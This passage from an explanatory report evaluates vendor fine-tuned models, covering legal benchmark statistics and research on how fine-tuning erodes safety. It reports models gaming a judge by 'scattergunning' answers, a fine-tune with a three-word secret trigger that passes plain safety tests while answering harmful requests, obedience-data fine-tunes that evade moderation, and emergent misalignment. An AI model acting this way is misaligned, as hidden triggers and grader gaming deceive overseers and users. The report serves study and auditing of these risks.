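| Mercor | Not stated | 14.9% |
| Artificial Analysis | Its own harness, prompts and judge | 26.7% |

The last figure comes from Moonshot's own site (Kimi, 2026), which reports an outside test. It is higher than Tenet's 19.7%, but it does not show that the untuned model is better, because Harvey's published results include no score for Tenet in that set-up.

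The tasks probably do not explain the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a private set of 120 tasks built by Harvey, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) also describes a private set of 120. They are probably the same tasks, apart from any later corrections, although neither tester confirms this. (Mercor's *Harvey LAB* does not identify its task set.) The set-ups differ much more. Artificial Analysis wrote its own prompts, left out Harvey's scripts for producing documents, and used one Gemini judge, whereas Vals AI averages two judges from other companies. Artificial Analysis also lets a model that fills its context window summarise its earlier work and continue. When Vals AI added that feature and made other repairs in version 1.1, Kimi K3's score rose by only two points, so the prompts or the judge are more likely to explain the gap.

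LAB scores are very sensitive to judge errors because a task counts as passed only if every criterion is met. Vidgen and colleagues checked the APEX-Agents judge against human experts and found that it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that the experts had marked as met. If errors were independent, a judge with that error rate would reject about 7% of perfect answers on a task with four criteria and about 60% on a LAB task with 50.

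The same rule makes small improvements look large. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Kimi K3 meets 93.5% of criteria and completes 12.9% of tasks, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% and completes 27.1%. Gemini leads by less than three percentage points on criteria but completes more than twice as many tasks. A lawyer may well care about that difference, since one wrong clause can spoil a contract, but a buyer should ask for both figures.

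Some of Tenet's 8.9-point gain on LAB may come from differences in the test setup rather than from training. The baseline score for Kimi K3 comes from Vals AI, which used a harness close to Harvey's, so the comparison is better matched than the published one on APEX-Agents. One known difference is a "finish" tool, with which the model declares its work complete. Harvey added it for training and kept it for the test. Vals AI has since added it too, and its newer score of 12.9% would reduce the gain to 6.8 points. But Vals AI's new version also removed 17 criteria that no model could satisfy, so that comparison isn't exact either. Harvey could settle how much of the gain came from training by publishing its own run of Kimi K3.

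### How large a gain has to be

Benchmark scores also depend on luck, because another set of equally hard tasks would have given a somewhat different result. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that pass rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured rate 95% of the time. The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

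LAB Contracts shows why this matters. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, introduced it as a set of 500 contract tasks, and Harvey tested Tenet on 50 that it had held out of training. Kimi K3 completed 9.3% and Tenet 11.3%. The standard errors are

- Kimi K3: √(0.093 × 0.907 / 50) = 4.1 points
- Tenet: √(0.113 × 0.887 / 50) = 4.5 points
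- the difference: √(4.1² + 4.5²) = 6.1 points

The 2-point gain is a third of its standard error, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 14.

Harvey must have run the 50 tasks more than once, because a single run cannot produce a score of 9.3%, even when two judges' results are averaged. The figures fit three runs, with 14 passes in 150 attempts for Kimi K3 and 17 for Tenet. On this reading, the 20% more tasks that Harvey says Tenet completed are three more passes, a difference of 2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference would be 3.5 points even if all 150 attempts per model were independent, which repeated runs of the same task are not. Showing that a gain of this size is real would take about 1,850 tasks per model, or fewer with a paired test, which compares the models task by task.

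The table applies the same formula to Tenet's other results.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Gain | Standard error of gain | Same set-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB (120 tasks) | 10.8% | 19.7% | 8.9 | 4.6 | Nearly |
| LAB Contracts (50) | 9.3% | 11.3% | 2.0 | 6.1 | Yes |
| APEX-Agents law (160), as published | 58.8% | 74.0% | 15.2 | 5.2 | No |
| APEX-Agents law (160), both in Harvey's harness | 67.5% | 74.0% | 6.5 | 5.1 | Yes |
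| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% | 6.2 | Number of tasks not given | Probably |

These standard errors are somewhat too large, because they assume one attempt per task and Harvey made eight on APEX-Agents. The correction is modest, because extra attempts reduce the chance variation within each task but not the variation from which tasks the benchmark contains. Vidgen and colleagues also made eight attempts per task, and their 95% interval for a score of 24.0% on 480 tasks was 20.7% to 27.3%, about a seventh narrower than the formula gives. With a similar correction, the 6.5-point gain is about 1.5 standard errors. That would be weak evidence alone, but every row in the table shows a gain, so training probably did improve the model by a few points on long legal tasks.

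### What Harvey did well, and what it left out

Harvey used held-out tasks for its own benchmarks and published enough detail for outsiders to break down the APEX-Agents result. It also reports a 6.2-point gain on Redline Bench, a contract-negotiation benchmark from the legal company Crosby, run in Crosby's standard harness. Harvey had not trained Tenet in that harness, so the gain is some of the better evidence that the training carries over. On the hard questions of PRBench, a test of professional reasoning, Harvey reports a rise from 36.0% to 36.8% and says the difference is not statistically significant.

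The most independent of Tenet's results comes from a test run and graded by Mercor. Harvey gave Mercor access to the model, and Mercor tested it on 100 private tasks from APEX, the predecessor of APEX-Agents, without showing Harvey the tasks. Fireworks AI lists this benchmark among those where Tenet's performance stayed about the same, so the result supports the claim that training did not harm legal knowledge, but not the claim of improvement. Mercor also had a commercial connection to Harvey, having helped it build the training data.

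A vendor may also have helped design the benchmark. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* credits Box and Harvey as collaborators on APEX-Agents, and Mercor (2026) adds that Harvey gave early feedback on the design and realism of the corporate-law scenarios. This doesn't mean that Harvey trained on the test, but a company that helps decide what realistic legal work looks like will probably train its model on similar work. A law firm with a different practice should therefore expect worse results than the benchmark score.

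When Harvey and Fireworks AI announced Tenet, they published no safety results for either model, such as refusal, over-refusal or attack success rates. The performance logs may already contain some safety evidence. Vidgen and colleagues searched their own logs for attempts in which a model deleted files without being asked, and found 36 in 30,720. Harvey's eight attempts at each of 160 tasks would have produced 1,280 logs for Tenet. At the same rate, only one or two would contain such a deletion, so a search could detect a large increase but not a small one.

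### Other sources of false gains

A model that has seen the test questions can score well without being more capable. Mercor published the APEX-Agents tasks, with grading criteria and reference answers, in January 2026, about six months before Kimi K3 came out. Harvey states that Tenet did not see the benchmark during training, but Harvey can vouch only for its own training, not for Moonshot's training of Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 had already seen the tasks, its score and Tenet's would both be too high, and the gap between them would be hard to interpret. One check is to compare results on public and private tasks of similar difficulty. If a vendor's model gains 15 points on the public tasks and 2 on the private ones, it has probably memorised some of the public tasks.

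A vendor's tuned model may get help in a test that the other models don't. LegalBench, an older set of legal reasoning tasks, marks many answers by exact text match, so a model that writes "the mark is fanciful" fails where "fanciful" would pass. Harvey fixed this for Tenet by constraining the format of its answers, but took the other models' scores from Vals AI. If Vals AI did not apply the same fix, Tenet had an advantage unrelated to legal ability. Harvey used these scores only to claim that Tenet had kept its legal knowledge, but a formatting advantage could hide a loss.

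A vendor could raise a model's score by giving it more reasoning effort or more attempts. On Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 8.1% with medium reasoning effort and 15.0% at the maximum. In the original APEX-Agents tests, GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on an average attempt, but it passed 40.0% at least once in eight attempts. Vendors sometimes label these figures "Pass@1" and "Pass@8", and a fair comparison uses the same one for both models.

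*Added retrieval.* OpenAI's Astra for Law leads that LAB leaderboard with 20.8%, followed by the general model GPT-6.2 Astra with 15.0%. Artificial Analysis notes that Astra for Law has a built-in legal search index. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) calls it a "model configuration", which leaves open whether OpenAI changed the weights. The 5.8-point lead is only about 1.2 standard errors on 120 tasks. To find out what any fine-tuning added, a tester would have to give the general model the same search index.

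A benchmark's judge can reward a style of answering. In July 2026, Bennett and colleagues found that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to a question that had only one correct answer, which Mercor calls "scattergunning". The judge checked whether the correct answer appeared, so extra wrong answers didn't lower the score. In September, Mercor released a revised benchmark with a judge that gives such responses no credit, and the change lowered some older models' pass rates by more than 20%.

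Harvey tested Tenet in August with the original judge, so Tenet's score might include some of this effect. Training also rewarded Tenet for including what the criteria required, though the preference for shorter documents would have discouraged padding. Harvey could regrade both models' saved answers with the new judge and publish the result.

A mismatch between tests can also make training look less useful than it was. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Applied Compute trained from GLM-4.7, using almost 2,000 of Mercor's expert-written tasks. The tuned model scored 26.6% on the legal tasks in a simple harness, while GLM-4.7 had run in a richer one. Foody and colleagues report that the richer harness often improves performance, so the mismatch may have favoured GLM-4.7. The tuned model's final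 answers were also about three times as long (1,956 tokens against 631), partly because GLM-4.7 often gave up with a short note that it could not find the files. The extra length is still a reason to repeat the test with a judge that penalises hedging.

### Medical models

Researchers ran into the same problems earlier in medicine, where many groups had trained general models further on medical text and reported better exam scores. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared each of seven medical language models and two medical models that also read images with its starting model. They chose the best prompt for each model and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models beat their starting models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8%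 and did worse in 38.2%.

Testers can use identical prompts to find out what training changed in a particular product, and separately chosen prompts to find out whether the fine-tuned model beats the best that a customer could get from the starting model. A prompt that the vendor wrote for its own model can make an equally good starting model look worse, so a careful tester puts the same effort into prompts for both models.

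The study tested open models on answering questions, and most of them had gone through continued pretraining on medical text. Later results suggest that fine-tuning can help more when it teaches a task the starting model does badly. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares Google's medical models with the general Gemma 3 models they came from. It reports improvements of 15.5 to 18.1% in classifying findings on chest X-rays and 10.8% on tasks that require a series of actions, though these are Google's own figures.

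The legal results of 2026 show a similar pattern with reinforcement learning on larger models. Tenet improved on long tasks with files and tools, but its scores on tests of legal knowledge hardly changed. Applied Compute's model ran code in 98% of its attempts, up from 19% for GLM-4.7, while its scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests did not change significantly. The starting models probably already contained most of the relevant legal or medical knowledge. A vendor's claim that training improved how a model works through a folder of documents is therefore more plausible than a claim that it added legal knowledge.

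### Running a matched trial

A buyer can get the missing number by asking the vendor to run the untuned starting model in the product for a short trial. A law firm would choose past matters that appear in no public benchmark, run each one through Tenet and Kimi K3 in the same harness at the same reasoning effort, and have lawyers grade the results without knowing which model wrote them. With 100 matters and pass rates near 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so a gain would have to reach about 13 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A smaller trial may still show the kinds of mistakes each model makes.

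The trial should also include a current general model. GPT-6 Astra scores 73.4% on the APEX-Agents legal tasks in Mercor's harness, about level with Tenet's 74.0% in Harvey's. The choice may then depend on cost. Fireworks AI puts Tenet at $5.92 per LAB task and Kimi K3 at $5.62, so Tenet is worth the extra 30 cents if even a small part of its measured gain holds up on the firm's own work.

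## Controlled experiments on what fine-tuning does to safety

A matched trial can measure safety as well as performance. A researcher tests how often a model refuses harmful requests, fine-tunes it on a known dataset, and repeats the test with the same prompts and judge. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. The experiment used Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without seeing the weights. The test had 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

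They first trained the models on a few harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama, ten pairs and five updates to the weights raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. A training service could try to block this by scanning customers' data, so the researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model calls itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and agrees to harmless requests. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of these examples, but training on them raised the rate from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama.

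The most important result for an honest vendor is that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers made models less safe. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of such data, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another public collection, had a slightly smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally made the loss of safety worse. The loss also varied by topic, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning among the weakest categories, so a test that covers only a few topics can miss it.

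Qi and colleagues also showed how a dishonest vendor could pass a safety test. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ordinary refusals and 100 harmful examples whose requests ended with three secret words. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain test requests and 63.3% when the secret words were added.

### The same experiment on newer models

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca examples. They measured the attack success rate and the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%.

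| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can destroy a model's refusals while doing much less harm to its abilities. That describes Qwen fairly well, but the same training lowered Llama's MMLU score by nearly 14 points. Training on 5,000 examples left Llama barely better than guessing, which is too poor for a vendor to sell.

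The LoRA models look more like commercial fine-tunes, because they kept most of their general knowledge. Training them on 100 examples did no harm. Training on 5,000 examples made Llama answer seven times as many harmful requests as before, but hardly affected Qwen. So a buyer can't assume that a recipe that was safe on one starting model will be safe on another.

Extra safety training before fine-tuning did not guarantee safety either. After training on 256 additional safety examples, the Llama model answered none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it answered 85.7% of them, compared with 75.4% for the model without the extra safety training.

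### Harmless data in nine languages

A vendor that adapts a model for another country may translate its training data. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, generated 1,000 harmless English examples and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on each language separately. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the training language. The table gives the share of English prompts that the three smallest models answered.

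| Model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Qwen3-0.6B probably did not become safer. It also answered fewer harmless requests after training, which suggests that the training damaged it.

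The larger models changed less on the English prompts, but that result may not hold in other languages. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned and tested Gemma-3-4B in English, it behaved almost as before. When they fine-tuned and tested it in Portuguese, it answered four times as many harmful prompts as the untuned model. A vendor that sells in Portugal but tests only in English could miss this change.

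The researchers used a high learning rate. With a gentler setting, Gemma-3-1B's rate after English training rose to 44.1% instead of 65.5%, but 44.1% is still well above 30.2%. Changes in general ability did not consistently match changes in safety, so good benchmark scores are not evidence that refusals survived. Results for other languages are less certain than for English, because the researchers translated the answers back into English before a judge graded them. Native speakers also found that about 17% of the Irish training examples they checked were inaccurate.

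### Customer-support messages and personal details

In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 pairs of real support messages about bookings, a kind of data that many companies have. They trained the models once with customers' personal details included and once with them removed. Averaged over the models, strong refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from 42.6% to single digits.

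The models that had seen personal details did worst. At least a tenth of their answers were both harmful and leaked such details. Choudhari and Singh conclude that companies should remove personal details for safety as well as privacy. This is sensible, but removing them did not prevent the loss of refusals. The tuned models also tended to steer philosophical questions back to support topics, so irrelevant answers, rather than help for an attacker, may have replaced some of the lost refusals.

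Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model leak more sensitive information. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports more leakage after supervised training on a synthetic dataset, but less overall on a small set of pathology reports, although the model leaked more names there too.

### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments above, the models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can also make a model misbehave without being asked to. They trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code that the user had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated topics. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested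 for teaching.

The teaching version is the important control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that its text is nearly identical to the harmful version's, so the code itself can't be what spreads. The two versions differ in the intent that the examples imply. A company that trains a programming model on buggy code might therefore do more harm by presenting the code as good work than by labelling it as flawed.

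Larger models show the effect too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was trained on risky financial advice, its share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Such figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers use a different judge or threshold to grade the same answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with its starting model and with a matched model trained on harmless data. Without the second comparison, an auditor could blame the content of the data for a change that any fine-tuning would have caused.

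One explanation for why training on a narrow set of bad examples causes broader misalignment is that the starting model already contains something like a bad character, which the training makes more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this directly. Bad data from four unrelated fields pushed the model's activations (the numbers it computes while working on a request) along the same few directions, which existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed those directions from the activations throughout training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. When they added the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad data, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the behaviour by changing the activations.

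*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

### Traits hidden in synthetic data

Someone who reads a dataset can spot bad examples, but not the traits passed on through *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. For example, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes showed a preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that some students began their answers with "Purrfect!"

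Vendors that train on another model's text can filter it by content, as the Olmo 3 team did, but such a filter can't remove a trait passed on through numbers. Cloud and colleagues did not see traits transfer, though, when the teacher and student came from different starting models. The risk is therefore greatest when a vendor trains a model on data from another model in the same family, which is another reason to ask which model wrote the data.

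Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also demonstrated it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for a vendor that trains all the weights. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

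### Do refusals depend on the first few words?

Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but" will almost always continue as a refusal, and one that begins "Sure, here are" will usually continue with help. Safety training can therefore have most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on data full of direct answers would then undo that effect by teaching the model to start answering at once. The "Absolutely Obedient Agent" examples fit this explanation, because they trained the model to open by agreeing.

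Guo and colleagues tested the idea by starting the damaged model's replies with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". They used two Llama models that had received extra safety training before being fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256. The opening words thus account for nearly all the damage in the first model and a little over half in the second.

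The team also checked which words a damaged model favoured at each layer. The signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. This suggests that the model still recognised harmful requests, as does the finding that ten refusal examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%.

In a further experiment, copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result gives little evidence about where the damage arose. The final layer's activations feed directly into the choice of the next token, so copying them would restore nearly all of the preference wherever in the model the damage began. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that the change happens mainly in the final layer.

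### A few sensitive directions

A related explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the space of possible weight changes. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ. For small changes, the damage to refusals is approximately

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the probability of the model's refusals responds to a change in each direction. If F is large in only a few directions, movement along those does nearly all the damage. *SafeTune* (2026), the paper on Seth and colleagues' software library, describes task training as overwriting this small region.

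Guo and colleagues found that the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. This supports the idea, but the difference is not dramatic. By another of their measures, refusals depended on about 8 directions and science questions on about 11.

Hawkins and colleagues looked at activations instead of weights. They measured how far fine-tuning moved the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest increases in harmful answers, the opposite of what we would expect if overwriting this difference caused the harm. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet often left their behaviour closest to the original. The distance moved is therefore a poor predictor of harm by itself.

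### *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*

Harmless training often weakens refusals, which is puzzling if only a few directions of weight change are dangerous. A random change to n weights puts only about d/n of its squared length into any d chosen directions. With 10 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 800 million. By this estimate, training on school mathematics should start out almost exactly at right angles to the sensitive directions and leave refusals unchanged.

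Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the right angle doesn't last. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let ∇g describe how the gradient changes as the weights move. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so after a short time t the change is

Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g.

The first term is at right angles to the sensitive directions and does no harm. The second term appears because the loss surface is curved, which turns the path as training proceeds, and it can point straight at the sensitive directions. Let γ be the strength of that pull, weighted by how sensitive the directions are. Movement into them then grows as γt²/2, and since damage is half the square of the movement,

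damage ≈ ½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A model could therefore pass a safety check early in training and fail soon afterwards, and a defence that only keeps the first updates away from the sensitive directions would not be enough.

Springer and colleagues' proof that the degradation is inevitable holds only if sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, training starts at right angles to those directions, and the curvature pulls training towards them. It also covers only the early part of training. The team confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated but did not measure the pull, γ, because calculating it for a real model takes too much compute. The most important condition therefore remains an assumption.

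The paper's experiments give mixed support. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had a judge score answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. LoRA training on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen's average score from 1.24 to 3.63. The paper says that every fine-tune increased harmfulness, but Llama's average went from 1.11 to 1.10 after the same training. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice raised both models' scores, whichever training method the researchers used.

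The team also calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. This score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones when the team trained all the weights, but it did not do so reliably for LoRA, which many vendors use.

### Drift in a harmful direction

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's weights move during fine-tuning. They trained one copy of a model on unsafe answers and used the change in its weights as a "danger" direction. Training another copy on safety preferences gave them a "safety" direction. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data with LoRA and recorded at each step how far its weights had moved along each direction.

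When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. The safety score dropped only from 5.0 to 4.0 over the first 6 units of movement, then fell below 1.0 even though the movement slowed. The weights of two Llama models also moved in the danger direction on both Dolly and Alpaca, though one model's safety score declined more evenly on Alpaca.

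The late collapse fits the warning that an early safety check can mislead. However, Springer and colleagues' theory predicts that the movement speeds up, whereas Wang and colleagues saw it slow down. They measured different directions, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it leaves the fourth-power formula without direct support.

Wang and colleagues created the danger direction by supervised training on answers that comply with requests. Harmless supervised training also teaches a model to comply, so some of the shared movement may come from learning to answer rather than from anything harmful.

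In its next, more practical experiment, the team scored each harmless example by how far it would push the model towards unsafe behaviour, then trained separate models on groups of 1,000 Dolly examples. Qwen3-8B answered 71.3% of harmful test requests after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% after training on the safest. Scores calculated on the 8-billion-weight model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-weight one, where the rates ranged from 28.9% to 2.0%. The choice of harmless examples can evidently have a large effect on safety, and some defences use this.

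### Similarity to the original safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that fine-tuning weakens safety most when the new data resembles the examples that taught the model to refuse. They suggest that similar examples use the same internal pathways, so the new training overwrites the old. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers made their own chat models from the Llama 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They trained some on the safety examples most similar to the later task and others on the least similar, then fine-tuned them all and measured the share of unsafe answers.

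They tried two amounts of safety data and four tasks on each size of model. The models with dissimilar safety data ended up safer in 15 of the 16 comparisons. On harmless tasks the largest gap was 10.3 percentage points, for the 13-billion-weight model trained to summarise conversations. But those two models already had average rates of 16.7% and 10.3% before the task training, so more than half of the gap may have been there from the start. The 7-billion-weight models started level, and their gaps on harmless tasks were 3 to 7 points.

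Similarity therefore seems to have a modest effect. The amount of safety data mattered more. After training on Alpaca, the smaller model gave unsafe answers to 32.3% of requests if it had previously been trained on all of the safety examples (about 7,700), and to 45.3% if it had been trained on only the 1,000 least similar ones.

The same paper suggests that uniform datasets, which specialist vendors tend to have, can make a model less safe. The researchers grouped Alpaca into clusters of similar questions and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists. The model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 56.3%. The rate rose to only 40.7% when they instead used 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had picked for their resemblance to harmful data.

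### Can safety be separated from skill?

*SafeTune* cites a finding that safety updates and capability updates are not linearly separable, meaning that no set of directions in the weights contains the changes to safety behaviour, such as refusals, and leaves out the useful ones. If that is right, a vendor that blocked or undid all movement in the safety directions would also lose some of what the model learned about law or programming.

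The persona experiment points to a similar difficulty. Removing the harmful directions from the model's activations during training prevented the misconduct, but removing them from the weight updates left the rate at 26.6%, almost unchanged from 27.7%. Training apparently produced the same activations through other changes to the weights. The LoRA runs on Qwen still kept most of both safety and skill without anyone sorting the weights into safe and unsafe parts, so a vendor doesn't necessarily have to choose between the two.

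### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Nearly all these experiments used supervised training on models with about 8 billion weights or fewer. The exceptions include the 70-billion-weight Llama model, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published. Composer 2 and Tenet are far larger than most of these models, and both went through reinforcement learning.

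Reinforcement learning may disturb other behaviour less than supervised training does. Supervised training pushes a model to copy its examples, including their habit of answering at once. A reward for solving equations does not directly push the model to change how it responds to a request for malware. Safety training can have side effects too. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that supervised safety training often lowers a reasoning model's scores on science and mathematics tests.

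*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is right. Models trained this way on mathematics and coding kept their safety behaviour on five sets of adversarial prompts. In the Olmo 3 run described earlier, the safety score even rose as reinforcement learning continued. But *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also cites studies in which other forms of reinforcement learning weakened safety.

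*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that handles requests for prescription refills. After supervised training taught it a safety procedure that included questioning patients, it asked an average of 2.8 questions. The reward used in the reinforcement learning that followed favoured efficiency, and careful questioning takes time. The model's overall reward rose, but its average fell to 1.3 questions, and its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. A variant that gave credit to individual steps preserved the high-risk score at an early checkpoint but did little better by the end.

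Whether reinforcement learning preserves safety behaviour therefore depends on whether that behaviour lowers the reward. Refusing to write malware doesn't lower a model's reward when it is training on equations, but asking a patient another question does lower it in medical training. Tenet's training is closer to the medical case because Harvey rewarded finished documents. An attempt that declined the work would have scored badly, and pausing to raise a concern would have earned nothing unless the criteria included it. This might have made Tenet less cautious in legal work without changing how it answers a request for a bomb recipe, so a buyer should test both.

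For Composer 2, the results on supervised training are more directly relevant, because Cursor used continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

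## Surveys of released fine-tuned models

A survey collects fine-tuned models that vendors and hobbyists have already released and tests each one alongside the model it was made from. The results therefore describe real products and the training methods used to make them. When researchers fine-tune a model for an experiment, they choose the data, the settings and when to stop training, and a vendor may choose quite differently.

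In a very small early survey in May 2024, the security company Robust Intelligence (2024) compared Llama-2-7B with three released fine-tunes for biomedicine, finance and law. The company, which sells protection against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training), reported that the fine-tunes were over 3 times as susceptible to them and over 22 times as likely to give a harmful response. Cisco has published the same research on its blog. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a 22-fold increase could be a rise from 0.1% to 2.2% or from 4% to 88%.

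### A hundred models

The largest survey so far is *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026). It covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, open models adapted under controlled conditions, and the starting models for those adaptations. It uses both general safety tests and field-specific tests.

All the fine-tuning was benign, meaning it was not intended to weaken safety. Measured safety still changed a great deal, in both directions. Models often improved on some tests and got worse on others. These results are more mixed than those of the controlled experiments described earlier, most of which found that harmless training either weakened refusals or left them about the same.

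Tests can give conflicting results because they measure different behaviour. A model fine-tuned for legal work that has learned to give long, careful answers might do better on a test of whether legal advice comes with proper warnings, and worse on a test of whether the model refuses to help with fraud. Both results would be correct, and an average of the two might show no change.

Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. In experiments by Fraser (2025), seemingly minor changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly large differences in safety results. A vendor that runs several safety tests and advertises only the best result could therefore make almost any fine-tune look like an improvement.

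The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, published its own account, *Out of Tune*. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *Fine-tuning foundation models causes unpredictable AI safety drift*, safety drift occurred regardless of the original model's size. Hawkins and colleagues found smaller changes in their larger models when they tested in English, but their largest model had only 4 billion weights. A buyer therefore can't assume that starting from a bigger model is enough protection.

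### Fourteen medical models

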